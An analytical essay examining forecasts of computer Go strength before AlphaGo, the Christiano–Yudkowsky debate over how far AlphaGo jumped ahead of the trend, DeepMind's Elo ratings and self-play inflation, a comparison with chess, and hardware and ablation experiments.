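The simplest starting point is 5 dan at the beginning of 2012, a rank the slower version of Zen had just reached. *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, a mailing-list post from that February, reported this as news. It warned that many players in Asia were much stronger than an amateur 5 dan, but did not estimate how much stronger. An extrapolation to those players' level depends on that distance as much as on the slope of the trend.

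On Wedd's scale, the gap between programs and the human champion was four stones. The handicap games of 2013 to 2015 mostly support this. Programs had an even record against 9-dan professionals at four stones, which means a gap of about three and a half. But several of those professionals, such as Ishida Yoshio and Cho Chikun, had won their main titles decades earlier, so the gap to the reigning champion was probably somewhat larger.

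Elo ratings give a larger distance. On DeepMind's scale, Brundage puts Lee Sedol at around 3,500 and the weakest hardware configuration of AlphaGo at around 2,200, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen. Those two programs were therefore at least 1,300 points below Lee Sedol, or 5.7 grades at DeepMind's 230 points per grade. Both programs were ranked 6 dan by then, so a 5 dan program would have been nearly seven grades below him.

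The table adds the distance that Bostrom's decade implies, eleven grades from 5 dan to 16 dan. It combines each distance with Grace's rate, the average rate for 1991 to 2015, and Zen's rate from March 2012 to January 2016. Dates are rounded to the nearest year.

| Distance from 5 dan to the champion | 1 grade a year | 0.7 grades a year | 0.26 grades a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 grades (Wedd's scale) | 2016 | 2018 | 2027 |
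| 7 grades (DeepMind's Elo scale) | 2019 | 2022 | 2039 |
| 11 grades (implied by Bostrom) | 2023 | 2028 | 2054 |

At one grade a year, the predicted date of champion-level play shifts by seven years depending on how many grades programs are assumed to have left to gain. People who agreed on the rate of improvement could therefore disagree about whether champion-level play was four years away or ten. At the slower rate, each grade takes almost four years, so the same uncertainty spreads the dates over more than two decades.

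The 2016 in the top left corner matches the actual date, but only with the shortest distance and the fastest rate. It also depends on the starting point. Starting the line from the 6 dan that Zen's strongest account reached in March 2012 changes 2016 to 2015 and, at the slower rate, 2027 to 2023.

By 2015 the best-known recent data fit the slow column. In March of that year the American Go E-Journal (2015) gave Zen's rank as 5 or 6 dan on KGS, no higher than three years before. Taken literally, an extrapolation of that flat trend would never reach the champion's level. Nobuo Araki, who was working on ways to make Monte Carlo programs stronger, also wrote in his doctoral thesis, *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ* ("Two information-engineering approaches to Go"; Araki 2017), that programs had hardly improved from around 2012 until 2015.

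A forecaster in 2015 could have used a longer period than the flat years. Zen rose from 1 dan to 6 dan between March 2009 and March 2015, an average of 0.83 grades a year including the slowdown. At that rate, it would have gained three more grades by late 2018. A careful extrapolation made in 2015 would therefore have given a date between 2018 and 2023 using Wedd's distance, and a later date using the Elo distance.

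### Brundage's defence of the forecasts

Brundage argues that people were surprised by AlphaGo because they relied on intuition. He writes that nobody had surveyed experts rigorously and that the few people who extrapolated from data "weren't that far off". He doubts that such forecasts would have suggested a wait of ten years or more at any point, though he says he hasn't checked this closely.

His only example is Yamashita, whose forecast he calls one year off. That is fair if the forecast is judged against the win over Lee Sedol in March 2016, since Yamashita's four years ended in 2015. Hsu's date also held up. Bostrom's was about eight years too late, even though he used a measured rate and had three more years of data than Yamashita. Three forecasts are too few to show that extrapolation worked, especially since accurate forecasts are more likely to be remembered.

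Yamashita's forecast is less accurate for the years in between. A line that rises one stone a year from 5 dan in June 2011 reaches 7 dan in 2013, 8 dan in 2014 and 9 dan in mid-2015. The best public programs kept up until 2012 and then stayed at 6 dan, so by mid-2015 they were three grades below the line. AlphaGo made up the difference a few months later. Yamashita overestimated how fast the existing programs would improve and could not have known that a much larger project would start, and these two errors happened to cancel. Brundage acknowledges the slowdown and says that Yamashita would probably have adjusted his calculation if he had repeated it a year before AlphaGo. That adjustment would have made the forecast less accurate.

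Brundage's doubt about "10 years or more" is better supported. The dates of 2018 to 2023 are three to eight years after 2015, and he writes that AlphaGo was perhaps "a few years ahead of schedule" compared with the reported performance of earlier programs. He also points to a burst of progress in the last months before the announcement, when other teams added neural networks to their programs. Still, combining the rate since 2012 with the Elo distance would have given a date in the 2030s. The estimate of "at least another 10 years" that Google attributed to experts was pessimistic but consistent with the data.

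Brundage's more important argument is that small teams with modest hardware had produced the earlier trend in KGS ranks, while a team of 15 to 20 people with far more computing power built AlphaGo. He thinks forecasters should have expected some improvement beyond that trend once a company committed such resources, and that it isn't obvious whether AlphaGo departed from a trend adjusted for those resources.

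He later ran into the same difficulty with a forecast of his own. In early 2017 he extended by eye the trend in programs' scores on a set of Atari video games, and predicted with 80% confidence that the best median score would be between 300% and 500% of a human tester's by the end of the year. He marked the forecast as true in Brundage (2018), *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, because a system called Ape-X reached 434%. But Ape-X used far more computation and practice than earlier systems, and the best score he knew of with resources comparable to those of 2016 was 223%. He warned that without this caveat, readers would overestimate the progress.

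Nobody seems to have published an adjusted trend for Go before AlphaGo. The closest thing Brundage mentions is a meeting of game-AI experts about a year earlier. According to one participant, Alex Champandard, people there generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. That was correct, but it didn't specify when progress would speed up or by how much. To predict that, a forecaster would have needed to know when such an effort would begin and how much a given increase in staff and hardware would improve a program's strength.

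## How far AlphaGo stood above the trend

When DeepMind announced the win over Fan Hui, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI who expects progress to come in sudden jumps, called it a break of at least a decade with the trend in computer Go. He took the figure from DeepMind's paper, but DeepMind had used it to describe how far away people thought such a win was, so it measured expectations rather than the trend. In September 2021 Paul Christiano, who expects progress to be mostly continuous, used DeepMind's ratings to estimate the size of the break in a written exchange with Yudkowsky. His first estimate was about six years and his second about ten, for the AlphaGo of 2017. The reliability of both estimates depends on how DeepMind made the ratings.

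### DeepMind's ratings

For the first set, Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo and five other programs, with at most five seconds a move. Each program ran on the best single-machine hardware it could use, except the distributed AlphaGo, which ran on many machines. They then used a program called BayesElo to compute the ratings that best explained the wins and losses. In 2017 Silver and colleagues added the later versions of AlphaGo, again at five seconds a move.

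| Program | Best KGS rank | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 5 kyu | 431 |
| Fuego | none given | 1,148 |
| Pachi | 2 dan | 1,298 |
| Zen | 6 dan | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone (2015 version) | 6 dan | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo on a single machine, 2015 | – | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo Fan | – | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | – | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | – | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days' training) | – | 5,185 |

The first paper gives 3,140 for AlphaGo Fan, a negligible difference.

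The gap between AlphaGo and the older programs is hard to measure because the older programs almost never won. The single-machine version lost one game out of 495 against them. That record corresponds to a gap of about 1,080 Elo points, but one more loss would have lowered the estimate to about 960, and with no losses the estimate would have had no upper limit. DeepMind therefore also gave Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi four handicap stones, which made the games closer.

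AlphaGo's results in those games were worse than its rating implies. With the handicap stones, Crazy Stone was rated 2,526 and Zen 2,413, so the single-machine AlphaGo should have won 89% of its games against Crazy Stone and 94% against Zen. It won 77% and 86%, which fits a lead about 150 to 160 points smaller in each case. AlphaGo Fan won 77% of its games against the single-machine version, which corresponds to a lead of 210 points, but their ratings are some 250 apart. BayesElo fits one rating per program to all the pairings at once, which seems to have made these gaps too large. AlphaGo Fan's true lead over Crazy Stone may be closer to 1,000 points than to the 1,215 in the list.

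Fan Hui's place on the scale has the same weakness. He played only AlphaGo, so any comparison between him and Crazy Stone depends on AlphaGo's lead over each of them.

### Christiano's first estimate

Christiano started from Grace's rate of about one stone a year and from programs of 4 to 5 dan in 2012. On DeepMind's chart, AlphaGo Fan was 4 to 5 stones above those programs, roughly four years later. He attributed one of these stones to the extra hardware AlphaGo used while playing. The remaining 3 to 4 stones were about what four years at Grace's rate would have brought, so AlphaGo Fan was close to the trend. The best humans were only one or two stones stronger, and he concluded that beating them was no big discontinuity either. That distance is plausible, because Brundage's figure of about 3,500 for Lee Sedol is some 360 points above AlphaGo Fan, or about one and a half of DeepMind's 230-point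 grades.

Christiano then acknowledged that this estimate understated the jump, because AlphaGo Fan was a prototype that was still improving fast. The best version on DeepMind's 2017 chart was about eight stones stronger than AlphaGo Fan, which put the program 7 to 10 stones ahead of the trend. He attributed about three of those stones to hardware and suggested describing the rest as six years ahead of schedule.

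Yudkowsky objected to both the unit and the starting point. He argued that Elo is the obvious measure of strength, and that anyone who converts the record into handicap stones after the event might have searched for a measure that made the result look predictable. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like in pawn handicaps. He also found the eight stones hard to believe, since it wouldn't have shocked him to learn that even perfect play could not beat Lee Sedol when he had a nine-stone handicap. He doubted the starting point because going from amateur 5 dan to professional 9 dan in four years seemed to him an enormous leap, and he suspected that programs had earned the 5 dan under narrow conditions such as fast games.

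Christiano answered that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, equal to the value of one stone around amateur dan level. His estimate in stones was therefore equivalent to one in Elo and couldn't hide anything that Elo would show. He added that the historical graph he relied on predated AlphaGo, so nobody had drawn it with hindsight.

### Can stones hide the jump?

Yudkowsky's worry was reasonable, though it did not apply to Christiano's calculation, because some conversions into stones do make AlphaGo's lead over the trend disappear. On Wedd's scale, Fan Hui is an amateur 6⅔ dan. AlphaGo's lead of about 240 Elo points over him adds roughly one grade, so AlphaGo Fan comes out at about 7⅔ dan. The best public program had reached 6 dan in March 2012. A gain of 1⅔ grades in three and a half years is slower than the long-run average of 0.7 a year, which puts AlphaGo Fan below the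 trend. AlphaGo Lee, a grade above the 9-dan Lee Sedol, comes out at 10 dan, a gain of four grades in four years, which is exactly the pace Grace reported.

DeepMind's handicap games are good evidence against Wedd's conversion, because they measure the gap directly in stones. The single-machine AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone, a 6 dan program, four handicap stones, which amount to three free moves. It still won 77% of the games, which is worth about one more grade, so it was about four grades stronger. AlphaGo Fan was about one grade stronger than that, or five grades above Crazy Stone. The Elo list gives a similar gap of 5.3 grades, at 230 points per grade, so Christiano's figure of 4 to 5 stones is fair. Wedd's conversion probably fails because it treats KGS and professional ranks as points on one evenly spaced scale.

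No such check exists for the later versions. Silver and colleagues report no handicap games for AlphaGo Zero, so its 14-grade lead over Crazy Stone is only its Elo lead divided by 230. That figure does not show that AlphaGo Zero could give Crazy Stone a 14-stone handicap.

The doubt about the 5-dan claims also has some support, since Zen earned that rank in fast games. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, when the 6-dan amateur Franz-Josef Dickhut played Crazy Stone in 2014, he was the strongest player yet to agree to a serious match against a program on even terms. Crazy Stone and Zen won only two of their eight games against him, which suggests that they were about 190 points, or most of a grade, weaker than a European 6 dan.

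An inflated KGS rank wouldn't affect the 1,215-point jump, because DeepMind rated Crazy Stone from its tournament games, not its rank. The objection matters only if the programs of 2012 were weaker than programs of the same rank in 2015. If they were a whole grade weaker, AlphaGo's lead over them would grow by 230 points, or about one extra year of progress.

### Christiano's second estimate

After this exchange Christiano redid the sum in Elo. He took 230 points as one stone and about 200 points a year as the earlier rate of progress. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above what he called the 2012 system:

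3,200 / 200 = 16 years of progress

Since it took only five years, the system was 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for hardware, and some more because self-play exaggerates differences between the strongest programs, and settled on 7 to 9 years. He later gave about ten years as his overall best guess. He conceded that this was much more than his earlier figure, and that he had understated how much of the gap was in reaching Lee Sedol's level. On DeepMind's list, that part is about 1,570 of the 3,256 points between Crazy Stone and AlphaGo Zero, or nearly half.

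Two of his labels are slightly off. One is the "2012 system", which must be Crazy Stone, since 3,200 points below AlphaGo Zero's 5,185 is 1,985, close to Crazy Stone's rating. But DeepMind tested the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, so the estimate assumes that Go programs made no progress between 2012 and 2015.

Christiano also wrote "AlphaZero", although the rating belongs to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero is a more general program, announced by DeepMind in December 2017, that learned chess and shogi as well as Go. It was probably weaker than the version of AlphaGo Zero on DeepMind's chart. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) gives the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero a rating of around 4,500. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against that version, which corresponds to a 70-point lead. A rating near 4,570 would have given Christiano 13 years of progress instead of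 16.

### Two slopes on two scales

Christiano's 200 Elo points a year looks irreconcilable with the 84 a year found by Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, who fitted a straight line to the strength of Go programs since the 1970s. They didn't have the programs play each other, however. They inferred each program's rank from the rank of its human opponent and the number of handicap stones, then converted that rank into points on the European Go Federation's scale. On that scale neighbouring amateur grades are 100 points apart, so:

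- 84 points a year at 100 points a grade is 0.84 grades a year;
- 200 points a year at 230 points a grade is 0.87 grades a year.

Both probably describe the same rate of progress in stones. DeepMind's 3,256 points and Thompson's 84 points per year are in different units, so dividing one by the other gives a spurious 39 years of progress for AlphaGo Zero.

European points are not Elo points at all, strictly speaking. Wang and colleagues give the federation's formula:

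P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + ((3300 − G_A) / (3300 − G_B))^7)

where G_A and G_B are the two players' European ratings. A 1-dan player has 2,100 and a 1-kyu player 2,000, so the ratio is 1,200/1,300 and the stronger player wins 64% of the games, which is worth 97 Elo points. (This formula is newer than the one behind the 71% quoted earlier for a 1-kyu player against a 2-kyu player.) Between 7 dan and 6 dan the ratio is 600/700, and the same 100 European points are worth 187 Elo points. Equal steps on the European scale therefore become larger steps in Elo as players get stronger, as DeepMind's handicap experiment also suggested.

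The agreement between 0.84 and 0.87 is also partly luck. Thompson's line covers the whole period, including AlphaGo and its successors, which should make it steeper than the trend before AlphaGo. Thompson and colleagues also quote ratings of 5,135 for AlphaGo Zero and 3,800 for the human champion Shin Jinseo. Neither can come from the current European scale, whose formula breaks down at 3,300. If ratings like these went into the fit alongside converted ranks, they steepened it further. The slope before AlphaGo was probably closer to the 0.7 grades a year of the 1991–2015 record.

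DeepMind's figure of 230 Elo points a grade is doubtful, and Christiano said he didn't fully believe it. In DeepMind's own tournament, GnuGo (5 kyu) and Crazy Stone (6 dan) were ten grades and 1,498 points apart, or about 150 points a grade. Pachi and Crazy Stone give 158. These values are rough because, as Silver and colleagues warn, the version of a program that earned a KGS rank may differ from the one they tested. If a grade is worth 150 points, even Grace's full stone a year is only 150 Elo points a year, not 200. The long-run rate of 0.7 grades a year, at 230 points a grade, gives almost the same number, 161.

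### The gap for each version

Each lead in the table below is the difference from Crazy Stone's rating of 1,929, the highest DeepMind measured for a program other than its own. The years are calculated with AI Impacts' formula, which divides the lead by the yearly rate of improvement and subtracts the time since the baseline. They are rounded to the nearest half year.

The March 2012 baseline assumes that the best program of that month was as strong as Crazy Stone in 2015, since both held 6 dan. It therefore excludes the part of AlphaGo's gain that made up for the missing progress between those dates. The October 2015 baseline starts from the match against Fan Hui, when Crazy Stone was a current program.

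| Version | Lead in Elo | Years ahead, from March 2012, at 200 a year | The same at 150 a year | Years ahead, from October 2015, at 200 a year | The same at 150 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (October 2015) | 1,215 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 8 |
| AlphaGo Lee (March 2016) | 1,810 | 5 | 8 | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| AlphaGo Zero (October 2017) | 3,256 | 10.5 | 16 | 14.5 | 19.5 |

AlphaGo Fan doesn't reach AI Impacts' ten-year threshold in any column, so Yudkowsky's figure of a decade is too high for it. AlphaGo Lee passes the threshold in one column. AlphaGo Zero passes it in every column, though only just in the first, which is closest to Christiano's assumptions.

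The rate since 2012 is a poor basis for measuring how early AlphaGo Fan was, because it rests on Zen's gain of a single grade, and a trend that is almost flat makes even a modest improvement look many years early. That rate, 0.26 grades or about 60 Elo points a year, gives a larger number, putting AlphaGo Fan 20 years early.

Against a trend of 200 points a year from March 2012, AlphaGo Fan was about two and a half years ahead. AlphaGo Lee added another two and a half years to that lead, Master about five and AlphaGo Zero one. Master made the largest gain, with a rating 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee's by January 2017. No version added ten years alone, so if AlphaGo was a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense, it was spread over two years and several versions, and it counts as a single jump only if DeepMind's whole project is treated as one event.

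### How much self-play inflates the ratings

The ratings for Master and Zero come mostly from games between versions of AlphaGo. These programs judge positions in similar ways, so one that reads a little further can beat another almost every time. The same improvement would probably win fewer extra games against an unrelated opponent, so a chain of such comparisons would exaggerate the total gain. In the methods section of the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues explain that they included the results of the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players, because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high.

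This grounding works for AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Lee won four of its five games against Lee Sedol, which corresponds to a lead of 240 points. Adding that to Lee Sedol's rating of about 3,500 gives about 3,740, almost exactly AlphaGo Lee's rating. The figures agree because the match result was used to calculate the rating, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. Five games is also a small sample.

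Against humans, Master won all 60 of its online games and a three-game match with Ke Jie. A program with a 95% chance of winning each game, which corresponds to a lead of about 510 points, has about a 5% chance of winning 60 in a row. So Master was very likely at least 500 points above the professionals it played online. DeepMind's ratings imply a much larger lead. *Truth from Zero* (2017), a blog post, puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best humans. Master was 327 points below Zero, which would put it nearly 1,200 points above them. The games against humans are consistent with that figure but support less than half of it, and the rest depends on games between programs.

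Wang and colleagues ran into this problem while studying how to defeat strong Go programs. They wanted to compare a copy of AlphaZero, limited to 800 simulations a move, with human players. Nobody had tested it against a human, so they estimated its strength from its measured lead over programs whose human rank was roughly known, and converted the result to the scale of goratings.org, which rates professionals.

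| Reference program | Its assumed human rank | AlphaZero's lead over it | Resulting rating of AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 10 to 11 kyu | 2,099 | 3,174 (about 300th in the world) |
| Pachi, 100,000 simulations | at most 4 dan | 1,230 | 3,419 (about 100th) |
| Pachi, 10,000 simulations | 2 dan | 1,868 | 3,813 (just below the top player's 3,845) |

A fourth chain, through AlphaGo Lee and its match with Lee Sedol, gives the program a rating slightly above Lee Sedol's. The three estimates in the table differ by 640 points, which is more than three years of progress at Christiano's rate. Much of this difference comes from uncertainty about the older programs. Wang and colleagues put GnuGo at 10 to 11 kyu on KGS, while DeepMind lists it at 5 kyu. Repeating their calculation with DeepMind's rank raises the first estimate from 3,174 to about 3,510.

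The two lines for Pachi are more informative because they compare the same program with different amounts of search. Running ten times as many simulations raised its rating among programs by 638 points. Wang and colleagues credit it with a gain of at most two grades against humans, from 2 to 4 dan, which is worth 244 points by the European formula. If these figures are right, the gain among programs was more than two and a half times the gain against people. The estimates of Pachi's ranks are loose, but the difference is in the direction Christiano assumed.

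Another calculation by Wang and colleagues limits how large the effect can be among the strongest programs. It estimates the strength of KataGo, an open-source program that learns much as AlphaZero does, when it plays from its neural network without search. The calculation starts from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals, and assumes that it would beat the best human at least nine times in ten. That put a later, improved version at a rating of 4,395 or more. Games between programs then put KataGo's bare network about 1,657 points lower, at 2,738, the level of a weak professional. This is consistent with results on KGS, where a nearly identical network ranked among players from the European top 100.

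If gaps between these programs were instead twice as large as they would be against humans, ELF OpenGo would have been only about 830 points above KataGo's bare network, at roughly 3,570. That is well below the top human's 3,845 and hard to reconcile with its 20 straight wins, five of them over a player who later became the world's number one. An inflation factor of two therefore looks too high for this chain. However, the anchor is an assumption, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that 20 wins without a loss show only that the winning rate was at least 83%, with 95% confidence.

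Halving the gains that DeepMind measured after AlphaGo Lee is thus a fairly severe correction. It lowers AlphaGo Zero's rating from 5,185 to about 4,460. Counting from March 2012, AlphaGo Zero's lead over the trend shrinks from ten and a half years to seven if the trend is 200 points a year, and from 16 years to 11 if it is 150. The correction brings the lead below the ten-year threshold under Christiano's assumptions, but not at the slower rate.

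A deeper problem is that Elo assumes players can be ordered by strength, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A beats C even more often. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program that beat KataGo in over 97% of games, at a setting where KataGo is stronger than any human, by leading it into a particular kind of blunder. Amateurs easily beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can describe these three players. A rating is an average over a particular pool of opponents, and AlphaGo Zero's pool consisted largely of other versions of AlphaGo.

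### The comparison with chess

AI Impacts did apply its formula to chess, the obvious place to look for a similar jump. It took the rating of the best program at the end of each year from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has programs play thousands of games against each other on standard hardware. Assuming a linear trend in Elo, it found no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. The only jump it thought worth noting was one of four years, in 2008.

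The testers caused part of that jump by moving some programs to a faster computer at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. The average program on the list gained 120 points, and the jump on the Swedish list was larger by roughly that amount than the jump on other lists whose hardware hadn't changed. Without the new computer, the best program's progress would have looked even smoother.

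When Christiano asked Yudkowsky what he expected the chess graph to look like, Yudkowsky guessed at a small rise for Deep Blue, then a flatter stretch, then a jump for AlphaZero, but said he had no strong opinion. The Swedish list can't really test this guess, because Deep Blue ran on purpose-built chips and DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so neither could be included. A Go list made by the same rules would have left out AlphaGo too, so it would have shown Zen moving from 6 to 7 dan between 2012 and January 2016, and no jump in October 2015.

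A direct match is a better test. In December 2017 AlphaZero played 100 games of chess against Stockfish, the champion program, and *Truth from Zero* reports 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. Counting draws as half, AlphaZero scored 64%, which is a lead of 100 Elo points. Thompson and colleagues find that chess programs improved by 37.6 points a year on average from 1957 to 2019, so AlphaZero was less than three years ahead of its strongest rival. In Go, AlphaZero's estimated rating of 4,570 puts it about seven and a half years ahead measured from the March 2012 baseline and 11 years ahead measured from the October 2015 baseline, both at 200 points a year. The same program and method thus produced a jump several times larger in Go than in chess.

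The comparison is not exact, because strong chess players draw most of their games against each other, while the half point in Go's komi rules out draws. Frequent draws keep even a clearly better chess program from scoring close to 100%. Dividing by each game's own rate of progress only partly corrects for this. The difference is still large, and Christiano attributed it to how little people had invested in Go programs before DeepMind did, which left an ambitious project much more room to improve on them.

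Programs also pulled ahead of the best humans much faster in Go than in chess. According to Thompson and colleagues, Stockfish was rated 3,547 in July 2021, 24 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. That was 665 points above the highest rating any human has held. AlphaGo Zero's measured lead over the best humans was more than 1,500 points 19 months after AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Even if self-play accounts for half of that lead, the other half is larger than Stockfish's lead.

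### The human range

AI Impacts seems never to have run its discontinuity formula on Go. Instead, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) estimates how long programs took to get from human beginner level to above the best humans. The first Go program dates from 1968, and by 1987 programs were better than beginners, although for this Grace relies on the same informed guesses by Fotland and Sensei's Library as in her earlier report. She puts the end of the crossing in 2017, so it took more than 30 years.

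Grace chose 2017 because AlphaGo beat Ke Jie in May of that year. Three games were too few to prove that the program was better than he was, so she added an argument from the October version, which beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. If the May version would win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half, assuming again that strength carries over from one opponent to the next. By DeepMind's ratings, AlphaGo Lee had already passed the best humans in March 2016, but a year's difference hardly matters over three decades.

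Go programs improved gradually through most of the human range, but the time they took to cross it is weak evidence about AlphaGo. If programs had continued from 5 dan at the start of 2012 at 0.7 grades a year, they would have reached the champion's level between 2018 and 2022, depending on the scale. The crossing would then have taken 31 to 35 years instead of 30, so AlphaGo shortened it by a few years at most. Most of AlphaGo Zero's lead over the trend lies above the human range, where Grace's measure doesn't count it.

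## Experiments that separate hardware from method

When AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, it ran on 1,202 CPUs (ordinary processors) and 176 GPUs (graphics chips, which do neural-network arithmetic much faster). Crazy Stone, the strongest older program in DeepMind's tournament, ran on 32 CPUs and no GPUs. The gap of 1,211 Elo points between them (1,215 with the rating from DeepMind's 2017 list) therefore reflects a much larger machine as well as a new method. To help separate the two, Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo with parts removed on the same machine, and also ran the same program on different machines.

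### How the networks guide the search

For each legal move a in a position s, AlphaGo's search tree stores three numbers:

- P(s, a), the probability that the policy network gives the move;
- N(s, a), the number of simulations that have tried it;
- Q(s, a), the average result of those simulations.

At every position on its way down the tree, a simulation takes the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

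Suppose move A has a probability of 0.40 and 99 visits, and move B has a probability of 0.02 and no visits. The fraction is 0.004 for A and 0.02 for B, so B's bonus is five times as large, and the search will soon try B unless A's results are much better. An unvisited move with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus one fortieth of A's, and the search may never try it.

At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo mixes the value network's estimate v with the result z of one playout:

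V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

Here z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. DeepMind set λ to 0.5. If the network's estimate is 0.2 and the playout ends in a loss, V is −0.4. Q is the average of the V values.

AlphaGo's policy network takes about 3 milliseconds a move, roughly 1,500 times as long as the 2 microseconds taken by the simple model that chooses moves in playouts. Because the networks are slower than the rest of the search, AlphaGo runs them on GPUs while CPUs run the tree search and the playouts. Until the policy network has evaluated a new position, the search uses rough probabilities from a model based on board patterns.

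AlphaGo's search used a policy network trained only on human moves. A version improved through self-play won more than 80% of its games against that network, but AlphaGo as a whole played better with the human-trained one. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because humans choose among several promising moves, which gives the search more to explore, while self-play concentrates on the single best move.

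### Removing parts of AlphaGo

Silver and colleagues tested seven variants of the program on one machine with 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs, at five seconds a move. The variants without a policy network used the pattern model's probabilities throughout.

| Variant | Rating | Wins against Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 | 100% |
| Policy network and playouts | 2,416 | 98% |
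| Policy network and value network | 2,177 | 74% |
| Value network and playouts | 2,077 | 80% |
| Value network only | 1,655 | 36% |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 | 8% |
| Playouts only | 1,457 | 5% |

With playouts only, AlphaGo is a conventional Monte Carlo program. This variant was 472 points weaker than Crazy Stone, although it had 50% more CPUs, so DeepMind's lead didn't come from a better conventional search. The two networks together added 1,433 points, which is more than the gap between AlphaGo Fan and Crazy Stone. The hardware wasn't quite equal with and without the networks, however, because the playouts-only variant didn't use the machine's eight GPUs.

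The share of this gain due to each network depends on the order in which they are added. Adding the policy network to the playouts gains 959 points, and then adding the value network gains another 474. In the opposite order, the value network gains 620 points and the policy network 813. Without the playouts, which AlphaGo took over from older programs, the full program is 713 points weaker.

These figures probably exaggerate the effect of each part, because similar programs played many of the games against each other. The four-stone handicap games against Crazy Stone and Zen allow a check. The full program won 77% of these games against Crazy Stone and the variant without the value network won 53%, a difference of 189 Elo points. Their ratings are 474 points apart. The same calculation for the other parts gives:

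| Part removed | Loss in rating | Loss against Crazy Stone with four stones | Loss against Zen with four stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value network | 474 | 189 | 192 |
| Playouts | 713 | 556 | 506 |
| Policy network | 813 | 511 | 630 |

Every part added less strength against other programs than in the ratings, and the value network added less than half as much. The handicap may explain some of this, because the value network learned from games that began on an empty board and may have judged handicap positions less well. Still, the pattern agrees with other evidence that self-play inflates ratings. It also suggests caution about the hardware experiments, in which AlphaGo played only against itself.

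The variants also allow a check of Brundage's remark that "even without MCTS, AlphaGo outperformed all existing systems with MCTS". If he were right, AlphaGo would hardly have needed match compute at all, because a program without search evaluates each position only once. The ratings contradict him. The policy network alone was 219 points above Pachi but 371 below Zen and 412 below Crazy Stone. (It is listed as winning every game against Zen, but the margin of error suggests that they played only about nine, and the result fits none of the others.)

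Silver and colleagues gave no rating for the stronger policy network, which was trained by self-play. Its score of just over 80% against the rated network would put it at about 1,760, and its score of 85% against Pachi would put it no higher than 1,600. Both estimates are below the ratings of Zen and Crazy Stone. Brundage may have had in mind the variant without playouts, which beat every older program but still searched a tree using the policy and value networks.

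### Adding processors

In the hardware experiments, Silver and colleagues gave each version of AlphaGo two seconds per move. The number of threads in the table is the number of simulations the program runs in parallel.

| CPUs | GPUs | Threads | Rating | Lead over Crazy Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 40 | 2,181 | 252 |
| 48 | 2 | 40 | 2,738 | 809 |
| 48 | 4 | 40 | 2,850 | 921 |
| 48 | 8 | 40 | 2,890 | 961 |
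| 428 | 64 | 12 | 2,937 | 1,008 |
| 764 | 112 | 24 | 3,079 | 1,150 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 40 | 3,140 | 1,211 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 64 | 3,168 | 1,239 |

The leads are approximate because Crazy Stone's rating comes from games at five seconds a move, and the smaller versions of AlphaGo never played against Crazy Stone. The version with eight GPUs is rated 2,890 at both time limits, so DeepMind probably used it to put the two rating lists on the same scale.

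The second GPU added 557 points, more than all the later ones together. Silver and colleagues don't explain this gain, but a single GPU was probably too slow to keep up with the search. One evaluation by the policy network took 4.8 milliseconds, so a GPU evaluating positions one at a time could process about 400 in two seconds, and it had to run the value network as well. With all eight GPUs but only one thread, AlphaGo was rated 2,203, about as weak as with a single GPU. On the same machine, its rating rose to 2,665 with eight threads and 2,890 with forty.

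The gains shrank quickly beyond two GPUs. Going from two to four added 112 points, and going from four to eight added only 40. The cluster that played Fan Hui had 22 times as many GPUs as the single machine and was 250 points stronger, or 56 points per doubling.

DeepMind's tests of different policy networks also show the value of speed. For a wider network than the one in the match version, averaging the predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of a position raised accuracy from 55.9% to 57.0%, but it also raised the time per evaluation from 7.1 to 55.3 milliseconds. Averaging raised the wider network's win rate against the match network from 67% to 69% when neither used search, but lowered its win rate against the match version from 55% to 5% when it was used in AlphaGo's search. The slowdown thus reduced AlphaGo's strength by about 550 Elo points, or more than 180 for each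 halving of speed, even though the predictions had improved.

The choice of method therefore depended on the hardware, because a network that improves a program on fast chips can make it much weaker on slow ones. Plaat recalls that people in the field widely considered neural networks too slow and inaccurate for games until 2013, when GPUs made it possible for a network to learn Atari games from pixels.

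### Brundage's hardware argument

Brundage based his argument on the version with 48 CPUs and one GPU, which he described as "only slightly higher than Crazy Stone and Zen". Crazy Stone used somewhat fewer CPUs, and in a brief search he found no other Go program that ran on more than about 36. He therefore thought AlphaGo was probably stronger than earlier programs on equal hardware, but by much less than the comparison between small machines and a large cluster suggests. He also pointed out that hardware alone had taken AlphaGo from strong amateur to professional level, which may mean human skill covers a fairly narrow part of the possible range.

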